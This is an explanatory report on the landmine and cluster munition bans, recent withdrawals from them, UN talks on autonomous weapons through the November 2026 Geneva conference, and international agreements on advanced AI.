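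Austria drafted a treaty, and governments discussed it in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels during the first half of 1997. In Brussels that June, nearly 100 governments signed a declaration in favour of a complete ban by December. Only governments that endorsed the declaration could take a full part in the final negotiations, which opened in Oslo on 1 September. Diana, Princess of Wales, who had walked through an Angolan minefield in front of cameras in January, died the day before the negotiations opened.

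The United States joined the process only in August, with conditions. It wanted an exception for Korea, where mines helped to protect Seoul from a large North Korean army nearby. It also wanted to keep the anti-personnel mines that it packed together with anti-tank mines, to delay the main obligations for nine years, and to be able to withdraw if its supreme national interests were at stake. Three years earlier, President Clinton had called at the United Nations for the eventual elimination of anti-personnel mines.

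Under the CCW's rules, the United States could have held up the text until it won concessions. In Oslo, delegates could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote, and the United States did not have the votes. Other governments feared that an exception for one dangerous border would lead to requests for many more. On 17 September the American delegation withdrew its proposals, and Clinton announced that the United States would not sign. The conference adopted the text the next day.

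After 122 states signed the treaty in December, it needed 40 ratifications to enter into force. It had these by September 1998 and entered into force on 1 March 1999, faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten, and they may not attach reservations.

Signing the Mine Ban Treaty did not stop Angola from using mines in wartime. Its government signed in December 1997, went back to laying mines when the civil war resumed in 1998, and ratified the treaty only in 2002, after the war had ended.

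### Lebanon, 2006

A single war played a much larger part in the ban on cluster munitions. These are bombs, shells or rockets that open in the air and scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets over a wide area. Many fail to explode and lie in fields and gardens like mines. American aircraft dropped about 270 million bomblets on Laos between 1964 and 1973. Campaigners launched the Cluster Munition Coalition in November 2003, after American and allied forces had used the weapon in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

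In July 2006 Israel went to war with Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, for 34 days. Israeli artillery, rocket launchers and aircraft spread cluster munitions across southern Lebanon. Jan Egeland, the UN's humanitarian chief, said that about 90 percent of these strikes came in the last 72 hours of the war, when a ceasefire was in sight.

An Israeli officer told the newspaper *Haaretz* that rockets alone had delivered more than 1.2 million bomblets. Human Rights Watch later put the total at up to 4.6 million. UN clearance staff thought that as many as a million had failed to explode. People returning to their villages found them in olive groves, on roofs and in the road. By January 2008 unexploded bomblets had killed or injured nearly 200 civilians.

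The war also settled an argument about how often bomblets with self-destruct devices fail. Israel had used one such type, the M85, and supporters of the weapon said only about 1 percent of them would fail. Researchers from Norwegian People's Aid, a British consultancy and Norway's defence research institute examined strike sites in Lebanon and put the failure rate nearer 10 percent. Britain owned M85s and had hoped a treaty would let it keep them.

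### From Geneva to Dublin

Three months after the ceasefire, the CCW's members held a review conference in Geneva. Around 25 governments asked for negotiations on cluster munitions, but the United States, Russia, China and Britain would not agree. The members agreed only to more expert discussion of explosive debris. On the last day, 17 November 2006, Norway announced that it would hold its own talks.

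Forty-nine governments met in Oslo in February 2007, and 46 of them promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 banning cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians". They met again in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. After less than two weeks of final negotiations in Dublin, 107 states adopted the text on 30 May 2008. This was 21 months after the 2006 Lebanon war ended. The Convention on Cluster Munitions entered into force in August 2010.

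The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of these weapons. Its definition leaves out a few weapons that carry fewer than ten bomblets, if each bomblet can find its own target and has electronic devices to destroy or disable it. The hardest argument in the Dublin negotiations was over alliances, because many NATO members expected to fight beside American troops who would still have cluster munitions. Article 21 lets them do so.

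Britain arrived at the conference hoping to keep some of its cluster munitions, but on 28 May Gordon Brown, the prime minister, gave up all of them. This was a real concession by a country at war, since Britain was fighting in Afghanistan and still had troops in Iraq. But British forces had last used cluster munitions in 2003, and the weapon was of little use against insurgents who lived among civilians. American negotiators had likewise been more willing to limit weapons that their troops in Vietnam were not using.

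The 2006 war in Lebanon brought forward a ban on cluster munitions that several governments were already moving towards. Human Rights Watch estimated that American and British forces used nearly 13,000 cluster munitions, containing up to two million bomblets, in three weeks in Iraq in 2003, but no treaty followed. By 2006, campaigners had formed a coalition, Belgium had passed its own ban, and Norway had suspended use of its stock a month before the war in Lebanon. European governments probably also found it easier to criticise Israel's use of the weapon than America's. The deadlock in Geneva that November persuaded the governments moving towards a treaty to stop waiting for the others.

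Lebanon joined the convention, but Israel did not. In August 2008, less than three months after the Dublin conference, Russia and Georgia both used cluster munitions in their short war. Neither country had taken part in adopting the text.

### How the organisers kept control

The governments that ran the two processes made a few choices that the CCW's rules would have prevented. One was to ask everyone to accept the goal before negotiating. Governments that would not endorse the declaration in Brussels in 1997, or a similar one in Wellington in 2008, could attend the final conference only as observers. Opponents could still argue over definitions and exceptions, as the Americans did in Oslo, but they could not spend the conference debating whether to have a ban.

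The organisers also announced the year of signature before they had a text. Diplomats could no longer stall by asking for more expert meetings, because ministers had already told voters when they would sign.

The possibility of a vote mattered in Dublin even though nobody called for one. Each delegation knew it could lose a vote, so it had to find allies for its amendments or drop them. In the CCW, a delegation could block an agreement without any allies.

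Campaigners attended the negotiations, brought survivors with them, and told newspapers at home what the delegates were saying. Davis and Maletta's *Multilateral regulation of inhumane weapons and other conventional weapons of humanitarian concern* describes both bans as the work of small and middle powers supported by such campaign networks.

The design also had a major drawback. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of both treaties, and mostly the same states would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons that copied the method. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Ukraine joined the mine ban but never the cluster munitions ban.

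The consensus rule then worked against the major powers. In 2011 the United States backed a CCW protocol that was weaker than the Dublin treaty and would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 governments, many already committed to that treaty, rejected the protocol, and it failed.

The bans had some influence on countries that never signed. Global Rift argues that even the main holdouts largely avoided using anti-personnel mines for years. American forces, for example, hardly used them after the Gulf War of 1991. That restraint was voluntary, and in November 2024 the United States decided to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty. Treaty members were holding a review conference in Cambodia at the time, and survivors there protested against the decision, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025).

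### Leaving while still at peace

According to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025), Lithuania was the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions or any other humanitarian disarmament treaty; its parliament voted to withdraw in July 2024, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025.

Twelve days later the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine ban, and the Finnish government announced its own plan on 1 April. All five parliaments approved withdrawal within three months. The Baltic states gave notice together in late June, and their withdrawals took effect in December 2025. Finland's followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland's in February. Dominican Republic Post's *Global landmine casualties hit a five-year high, driven by Myanmar, Syria* (2026), a reprint from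 Al Jazeera, reports that the countries gave similar reasons, citing the "security situation in our region".

None of the five was at war, and the treaty's rules may have encouraged them to leave when they did. Under Article 20, a withdrawal takes effect after six months unless the country is then in an armed conflict, in which case it must keep to the ban until the conflict ends. The drafters wanted to stop governments from dropping the ban when it mattered. As a result, a government that fears an invasion and wants to be free of the ban during it has to leave while still at peace, even though the invasion may never come.

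Norway also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it has stayed in both treaties, so a border with Russia does not make withdrawal inevitable. Norway had less to gain by leaving than the countries that withdrew, because its border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long. It also had more to lose, because it had hosted the final negotiations on the mine ban and started the process that led to the cluster munitions ban.

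Finland has gone furthest in acting on its decision. Newdick (2026), in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*, reports that the Finnish army wants about a million mines of two domestic designs, one triggered by pressure and one by a tripwire, for about $110 million. Finland had signed no contract by October 2026. It aims to start production in 2028, plans to train every conscript to use the mines, and promises to lay none in peacetime. The purchase would roughly restore the stock it held before joining the treaty in 2012.

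### Ukraine's "suspension"

Ukraine could not leave in this way, because it was already at war. In June 2025 President Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal, and in July Ukraine notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war.

The legal objection to Ukraine's attempted suspension is that members promise "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines, and the treaty contains no procedure for suspending that promise. Article 20 keeps a country at war, as Ukraine is, inside the ban. General treaty law does allow a government to suspend some agreements when circumstances change unforeseeably, but the people who wrote a ban on a weapon of war plainly foresaw war. Canada and the UN have said that the treaty does not permit a suspension, according to Global Rift. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings*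 (2025) calls the attempt unlawful.

Ukraine bases its answer more on fairness than on law. Its foreign ministry says that Russia, which never joined the mine ban, has used mines extensively since 2014, and that these weapons have given the aggressor "an asymmetric advantage" since the full-scale invasion. By February 2026 Ukraine listed about 132,000 square kilometres of its territory, more than a fifth of the country, as possibly contaminated by mines and unexploded ordnance.

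Ukraine has also used mines. In December 2025 the Monitor's researchers reported growing signs that Ukraine was using them, though the scale was unclear, according to Arab News' *Landmine casualties swell amid ban challenges*. Their 2026 report listed Ukraine among the users. The researchers said at a press conference, transcribed in UNOG Newsroom's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025), that Russia and Ukraine had between them used at least thirteen types of anti-personnel mine since February 2022.

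Both armies also use cluster munitions, which neither country has banned. The United States began supplying them to Ukraine in July 2023. In 2026 it disclosed plans to send more, and so did Turkey, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026). Russia used North Korean cluster munitions in attacks in 2025.

### Do the mines help?

Finland has a long border with Russia and a small population. Its defence plan is to mobilise quickly and slow a larger attacker until help arrives. Mines would hold up enemy infantry in places that Finland has too few soldiers to guard. The United States made much the same argument about Korea in 1997.

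The war in Ukraine seems to support this argument. In the summer of 2023, deep Russian minefields did much to stop a Ukrainian offensive in the south, although the attackers had Western tanks and mine-clearing vehicles. But those fields mixed anti-personnel mines with anti-tank mines, and the Ottawa treaty allows anti-tank mines, so Finland could have laid them without leaving. The case for leaving therefore depends on what anti-personnel mines add. They mainly protect the anti-tank mines, which soldiers on foot could otherwise lift by hand at night. It is hard to say how much that protection is worth now that armies watch much of the front with drones.

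Campaigners doubt that anti-personnel mines have much military value. A 1996 ICRC study of 26 conflicts since 1940 found none in which they had played a major part in deciding the outcome. This weakens the case for withdrawal less than it seems to, because few single weapons decide wars and Finland wants mines only to delay an attacker.

Their stronger argument is that a defender lays mines on its own soil, where they can hurt its farmers and returning refugees after the war. *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026), written for the British charity Action on Armed Violence, warns of civilian casualties and of damage to the ban itself. Finland's promise to lay mines only in an emergency reduces the risk in peacetime but not after a war.

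Tamar Gabelnick, the ICBL's director, is more worried that other governments will follow. In December 2025 she urged members to speak out and "prevent further departures", according to ScheerPost's *Truly barbaric number of people killed or maimed by landmines* (2025). So far only the five have left. Lebanon joined the mine ban on 1 May 2026, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026), and the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025, so the treaty has 162 members, only slightly fewer than before the withdrawals. But the countries that left were the members with the most reason to expect a large war, and a ban matters most in such countries.

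### Casualties, stockpiles and money

Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10 percent more than in 2024 and the most since 2020, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary of the ICBL's annual survey published by the British clearance charity Mines Advisory Group. At least 1,955 of them died, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), a Norwegian report on the survey. About 84 percent of the casualties were civilians.

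The five withdrawals did not cause the rise, since none of those countries has laid a mine. Myanmar, which is outside the treaty, had 1,891 casualties, more than any other country. Its army and the army's opponents both use mines. Syria, also outside the treaty, had 1,602, an increase of more than half. The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that Syria's war was largely over and that large numbers of civilians had gone home after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024.

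Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). Attacks caused 946 of the casualties and leftover bomblets caused the other 117. MAG puts the increase over the previous year at almost 240 percent. Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, Thailand and Iran used the weapon between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Thailand fired cluster munitions into Cambodia during a border conflict, and Iran fired them repeatedly at Israel. All five countries are outside the convention.

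No member of the Convention on Cluster Munitions is confirmed to have used the weapons since 2008, although investigators have not yet established who used them in May 2026 in the north of Mali, a member state. This record is better than the mine ban's, but the convention has had an easier test, because no member has yet faced an invasion on the scale of Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Stockpile destruction is the clearest achievement of both bans. Ninety-four countries have finished destroying their anti-personnel mines, more than 55 million in all. Forty-two members of the cluster convention have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions holding 179 million bomblets. Finland shows that a country can rebuild a stock, but this takes years and a factory, so a member that gave up its mines cannot go back to them in the first week of a war.

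Thirty-two members of the Mine Ban Treaty have cleared all their known minefields. Croatia was the most recent, finishing in 2026, more than 30 years after its war. Anti-personnel mines contaminated land in 99 states in 1999 and in 57 by 2024. According to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), teams cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025, but released less land than the year before.

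Mines Action Canada lists new production of cluster munitions in nine countries outside the convention, including Poland and Romania. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them, but the country has since resumed production under a three-year contract with the US Department of Defense. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a planned delivery of almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026).

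The members of the cluster convention held their third review conference in September 2026 in Vientiane, the capital of Laos, which has more unexploded bomblets than any other country. The agenda included membership and funding. The United States, which had dropped the cluster bombs on Laos, froze its foreign aid in February 2025, interrupting clearance across Southeast Asia. The cuts also closed the main long-term project that helped survivors in Laos.

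## Autonomous weapons talks, 2013 to 2026

Autonomous weapons leave less evidence than mines or bomblets, because a crater doesn't show whether a person or a computer chose the target. But the talks on them are an unusually good test of how an active war affects negotiations. They began more than eight years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and have continued for almost five years since, in the same forum and under the same consensus rule.

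### Eight years of talks before the invasion

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal expert meetings for three years before setting up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). According to Boulanin's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in a SIPRI yearbook, the question from the start was whether the weapons needed a new binding rule, such as another CCW protocol.

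In 2019 the members adopted eleven guiding principles. Under these, international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, people stay responsible for decisions to use them, and governments should consider the risk that terrorists will acquire them. The principles have no legal force and mostly restate duties that states already had.

Governments disagreed about which weapons to count as autonomous. *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler, 2022), a paper for the German think tank SWP, reports that most states accepted the Red Cross's broad definition, which covers any weapon that picks its own targets. China wanted to count only systems that could change or expand their own mission. Hardly any weapon does that, so a ban on China's terms would have restricted China very little. In 2021 France proposed banning systems that could both choose targets and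 rewrite their mission, and regulating those that chose targets within limits set by an operator. Germany supported the idea.

The United States also disliked the phrase "human control", which most other delegations wanted. American officials took it to mean that someone must be able to intervene directly in the weapon. They preferred "human judgment", which concerns the weapon's effects. For example, a commander who thinks carefully about what a drone will probably hit before launching it has used judgment, even if nobody can call the drone back.

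The members' review conference of December 2021 was supposed to settle what to do next. That year the GGE had failed to agree on a report, mostly because Russia, India and Cuba opposed nearly everything in the draft, and its Belgian chair had to publish the text as his own summary. Klare (2022) reports in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* that Austria, New Zealand and many others wanted a ban, while Russia and the United States, both of which were developing such weapons, would accept no more than a code of conduct. The conference ended on 17 December with an agreement to hold ten more days of discussion in 2022. The GGE's new mandate was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", which did not commit any member to a treaty.

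Sixteen states issued a statement condemning the abuse of consensus, without naming Russia. Brazil, Chile and Mexico said they were willing to seek a treaty elsewhere. So the talks were already deadlocked ten weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, and Russia and the United States were on the same side of the argument.

### Geneva after the invasion

The GGE's next session opened on 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Most delegations used the first day to condemn Russia. The Russian delegates asked for a postponement, arguing among other things that Western sanctions had discriminated against their experts, who could not fly directly from Moscow to Geneva. Two days into the five-day meeting, delegates were still debating whether to proceed.

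The Brazilian chair, Flávio Damico, got around the problem by turning the session into an informal meeting, where the normal rules of procedure did not apply. Delegations could then discuss one another's written proposals. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues call Russia's behaviour a boycott. Boulanin writes that the Russian delegation sat in the room, mostly silent, and spoke only about Ukraine. Many delegates walked out when it made its closing remarks.

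Supporters of a ban thought the war strengthened their case. Russia and others had long argued that existing law was enough to govern autonomous weapons. On the eve of the session, Acheson (2022), in *Autonomous weapons in a time of war*, an editorial for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, pointed to the hospitals, homes and schools that Russia was bombing and asked how well that law was working. This is a fair point about Russia but a weaker argument for a new treaty, since a government that ignores existing law might ignore a new one too, and the weapons hitting Ukrainian cities that week were mostly ordinary shells, bombs and missiles.

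The July session went a little better, because Russia sent a full delegation and the chair had a draft text to work from. But Russia, with occasional support from Cuba and India, kept raising points of procedure, many of them about whether campaigners could attend. This took up much of the time for discussing the draft. The group adopted a report after removing most of the chair's language on human control and accountability, leaving only a recommendation that discussion of the proposals should "intensify" in 2023.

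Most of the other governments moved closer together in 2022, when states submitted ten papers to the group. Britain, Russia and a group led by the United States argued for voluntary measures to help armies follow existing law. Most of the rest wanted new limits. China and, separately, a European group that included France, Germany and Finland favoured a two-tiered approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the use of all others. Several Latin American, African and Asian states wanted the rules in a treaty. The United States conceded that the two-tiered approach was compatible with its own paper, but thought it too early to discuss the rules' legal form.

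Verification would be difficult under any of these plans. The same drone can fly under a pilot's control or pick its own targets, depending on its software, and a government that let foreign inspectors read that software would be showing them how to defeat the weapon. This is an extreme form of the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. However, a rule without inspectors would not be unusual. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues studied 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that almost 40 percent had no oversight of any kind.

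The GGE therefore lost some meeting days because of the invasion, and Russia had new grievances to raise, but its objections to the substance were the same as before. Members kept the group going after July 2022, although Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues had expected them to declare it a failure. In November 2023, with the war in its second year, the CCW's members, including Russia, told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and to finish by 2026. This mandate was stronger than the one they had agreed before the invasion.

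By March 2026 the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, had a draft that required "context appropriate human judgment and control", combining the American term, "judgment", with its rival, "control". He warned that if governments waited they would be "overtaken by technological developments".

### Votes in New York and declarations elsewhere

Outside Geneva, no single state has a veto. In October 2022, Austria read a statement on autonomous weapons to the General Assembly's disarmament committee on behalf of 70 states, including the United States, which had always opposed a treaty. Boulanin treats this as a sign that even major military powers were willing to develop norms for these weapons, though the signatories said they did not mean to start a separate process.

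The following July the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a treaty by 2026 banning autonomous weapons that operate without human control. That autumn Austria and others put the first resolution on the subject to the disarmament committee, and 164 states voted for it. The number in favour fell to 161 the next year and 156 the year after, then rose to 163 in October 2026.

These majorities are large, but they haven't grown even as the wars in Ukraine, Gaza, Sudan and Iran gave new reasons for concern. Russia voted against the first three resolutions. The United States voted for the first two and against the third, in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office. The resolutions are also easy to support, because they are not binding and have mostly asked for reports, for consultations, and for the Geneva group to finish its work. A month after 163 states voted for the latest one,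 campaigners counted only 98 that supported or were open to negotiating a binding treaty in Geneva, though the CCW has 65 fewer members than the UN.

Some governments tried political declarations that covered military AI in general, not only weapons that choose their own targets. In February 2023 the Netherlands held a summit in The Hague on the responsible military use of AI. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a brief call to action. The Dutch had not invited Russia, and Israel attended but did not sign. The American government also launched its own declaration there, with more specific commitments on testing, training and senior review. More than 50 states have since endorsed it, but China and Russia have not.

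About 60 states endorsed a fuller "blueprint for action" at a second summit in Seoul in September 2024, but China declined. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in early February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed a set of twenty principles, and neither the United States nor China signed.

As the fighting spread, the declarations lost the support of the United States and China, the two countries with the largest military AI programmes. Declarations are supposed to be easy to agree on, so they should have gained signatures if war were the main thing pushing governments towards limits. War doesn't obviously explain the losses, since China is not fighting anyone and the A Coruña summit took place three weeks before the United States attacked Iran.

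### Software and drones in four wars

Armies now use computers in attacks in several ways, most of which fall outside the definition that delegates in Geneva have been discussing.

In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between small drones and their pilots. One solution is software that locks on to a vehicle the pilot has picked out on the screen and flies the drone the last few hundred metres, even if the link fails. A person still chooses the target, so this is not strictly an autonomous weapon, but software that can follow a vehicle through smoke and jamming is not very far from software that can find one. In 2022, Acheson described Russia's Lancet drone, which flies around an area before diving on a target, as having some autonomous functions.

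The controversy in Gaza is about the use of software to identify targets. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* quoted intelligence officers who described Lavender, a system that scored Gaza's residents by how closely their behaviour resembled that of known militants. It marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined every target independently. In both accounts, people approved the strikes and carried them out.

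Both sides in Sudan's civil war have sent armed drones against towns, hospitals and power stations far from the front. Most public evidence from Sudan concerns drones that a pilot steers or that fly to coordinates set before launch. Iran's long-range attack drones also fly to preset coordinates. The best-documented American use of AI in the Iran war is in planning, where software sorts intelligence and helps staff draw up targets.

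Campaigners believe that drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in a few places but not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Nobody has yet documented a massacre by a weapon that selected its own targets. The deaths that have shocked people came from weapons aimed by humans, often with a computer's help.

### The school in Minab

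On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths, including more than 110 children, but outside investigators have had little chance to check the figure.

Wan and colleagues cite a *Military Times* investigation, which found that the missile had probably worked properly and that the Americans had chosen the wrong target. The Pentagon uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine intelligence from many sources and identify possible targets. By this account, Maven had processed old data that still listed the site as a military compound, although it had been a working school for more than ten years. Press accounts of a preliminary American inquiry also blamed outdated intelligence and said the school was next to a naval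 base that had once included the building.

The evidence that the data was stale is therefore reasonably good, though mostly second-hand. Wan and colleagues also argue that the people in charge effectively deferred to the software because they were working at a machine's pace. This is plausible, but they give no evidence of what the officers who approved the strike saw, or how long they had to look at it. Militaries made the mistake of relying on stale data before they had AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA relied on maps that predated the embassy's move.

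Evidence would count against Maven in particular if it showed that the system let planners approve many more targets in a day than they could check, and that an old error an analyst might once have caught went through as a result. Whether this happened depends on staffing and time as much as on software, and only the Pentagon has the records to answer it.

A treaty on autonomous weapons along the lines discussed in Geneva would probably not have applied to the Minab strike, because a Tomahawk flies to a target that people have selected beforehand. Campaigners can reasonably say that the strike shows where machine-speed warfare leads, but governments that oppose a treaty can just as reasonably say that existing law already required the planners to verify what they were attacking.

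### Whether the wars changed anyone's mind

The American position has shifted towards fewer limits since 2022. The United States joined the Austrian statement that year and voted for the first two UN resolutions. It then voted against the third, refused to sign at A Coruña, and created an Autonomous Warfare Command in the Pentagon in October 2026. The shift began with the new administration in 2025, a year before the war with Iran. American diplomats went to Geneva in November 2026 with much the same view of binding rules as before Minab.

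Russia's argument that existing law is sufficient has not changed since 2021. Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. All three have been at war in 2026, but they already opposed such rules before 2022, when they were building these weapons and not yet fighting the present wars. Their opposition is therefore not strong evidence that war makes states refuse limits.

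The invasion of Ukraine had a clearer effect on Germany. The government that took office in December 2021 had promised to help outlaw weapons "completely beyond the control of humans". Three days after the invasion, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a special fund of €100 billion for the armed forces. In summer 2022, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, who wanted regulation, advised Berlin to consider the military benefits of autonomy, such as speed, precision and protection for its own troops. But Germany was already cautious about a treaty before the war, and had proposed a non-binding declaration with France in 2017.

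The comparison with cluster munitions suggests why the recent wars have had so little effect. Lebanon was attacked with cluster munitions in 2006 and later joined the ban on them. Ukraine is also a victim of war, but it is short of soldiers, depends heavily on drones and is developing more autonomous ones as fast as it can, with European countries helping to pay. It might have been the most persuasive advocate for a ban on autonomous weapons, but it has strong reasons not to want one.

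### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW's seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, chaired by the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a binding protocol. The Red Cross, supported by Guterres and Pope Leo XIV, wanted binding rules within a year. Midway through the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published its tally, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. According to Jurist, the count included states that were only open to negotiating such an instrument.

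Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. It also objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). The chair had to cancel some formal meetings, and delegates carried on informally, as they had in March 2022. Russia's delegates cited a 2024 paper in which Moscow argued that the group must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, called it "premature" to think the time had come for restrictions or bans.

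The United States offered five more years of talks aimed at voluntary guidelines, and did not fight over procedure. Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reports by Politico and NPR. Russia's tactics attracted most of the blame, and they were convenient for governments that wanted the same result but preferred not to ask for it publicly.

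The European Union called for an "ambitious negotiating mandate" but left the legal form open because its members disagreed. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among the seven proposers. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and voluntary parts, and Germany spoke of an "international instrument".

The EU diplomats did not list China among the opponents. China had told the GGE in 2021 that it favoured regulation, and in a 2022 paper it accepted the two-tiered approach. But a government using China's narrow definition can support a ban and keep almost everything it is building. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues doubted in 2022 that China wanted to submit to regulation.

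*Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that by Friday evening the conference had run past its deadline and negotiators were considering a non-binding deal. Delegates spent hours that night on a few words, including "elaborate" in place of "negotiate". In the last hours, several governments that had wanted a treaty, including Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, softened their positions. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they were afraid of leaving with nothing. Thöni announced the deal at about half past four on Saturday morning.

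The GGE will draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The members will then decide, and Russia or the United States can still refuse a binding text in 2028. Compared with the American offer, the supporters of a treaty got two years instead of five and kept open the possibility of binding rules, but they did not get the commitment to a treaty that they had proposed.

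On paper, the group's current mandate is its strongest so far. In 2021 the group was to consider "possible measures", in 2023 to formulate elements of an instrument, and now to write the instrument itself. Two of these three steps came during the war in Ukraine, and Russia accepted both, which is evidence against the view that a belligerent will block everything. But progress has been slow for a subject that changes every few months, and each step left out legal force, the one thing the objectors cared about.

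### The verdicts

Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, quotes a Swiss foreign ministry statement calling the mandate "a significant step forward." Thöni told reporters after the night's talks that diplomacy could still deliver results in a divided world. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, praised a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the outcome could also be seen as falling short, since Guterres had wanted a binding agreement this year.

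The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". On 24 November, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric told the Security Council that no technology should put fighting beyond the limits of human control, according to a second ICRC (2026) statement.

Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Max Tegmark, the physicist and AI researcher who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year, while these weapons enable atrocities". He is right about the years, but whether autonomous weapons have enabled atrocities depends on how much of what happened in Minab and Gaza was due to the software, and the public evidence so far doesn't settle that.

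A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, blamed his own profession, saying, "Diplomats are very slow." Guterres's deadline for a treaty runs out in December, and he leaves office at the end of that month.

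## Agreements on advanced AI since 2023

While diplomats in Geneva argued about autonomous weapons, governments reached several agreements on AI in general, especially the most capable models. The wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran have not prevented these agreements, but only one is legally binding, and it does not cover national defence.

| Agreement | Date | Who agreed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
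| Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States, China, Israel and Ukraine, and the European Union | None |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Open for signature from 5 September 2024 | Ten signatories on the first day, including the United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union | Binding on those that ratify it |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear launch decisions | 16 November 2024 | United States and China | None |
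| UN scientific panel and global dialogue on AI | 26 August 2025 | UN General Assembly, without a vote | Creates two bodies but no duties for states |
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel | 25–26 September 2026 | United States and China | None |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 9 November 2026 | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies | None |

### Leaving the armed forces out

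The Bletchley Declaration came from a summit in England that opened less than four weeks after Hamas attacked Israel and the war in Gaza began. The signatories recognised that the most advanced models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and promised to study the risks together. The declaration covers dangers such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biotechnology. Israel and Ukraine both signed while at war. Britain had announced the summit in June 2023, so the Gaza war did not prompt it. The war did not deter anyone either, perhaps because the signatories promised nothing that affected their armies.

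The signatories changed at later summits. China did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul in May 2024 but signed the one in Paris in February 2025, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris meeting that too much regulation could kill a new industry, and Britain complained that the statement did not do enough to address national security. The American refusal had more to do with the change of administration than with any war.

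The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the European Union, wrote the only binding agreement, a convention on AI. Parties must ensure that public authorities' AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must address the risks from private companies' systems in a suitable way. The convention takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

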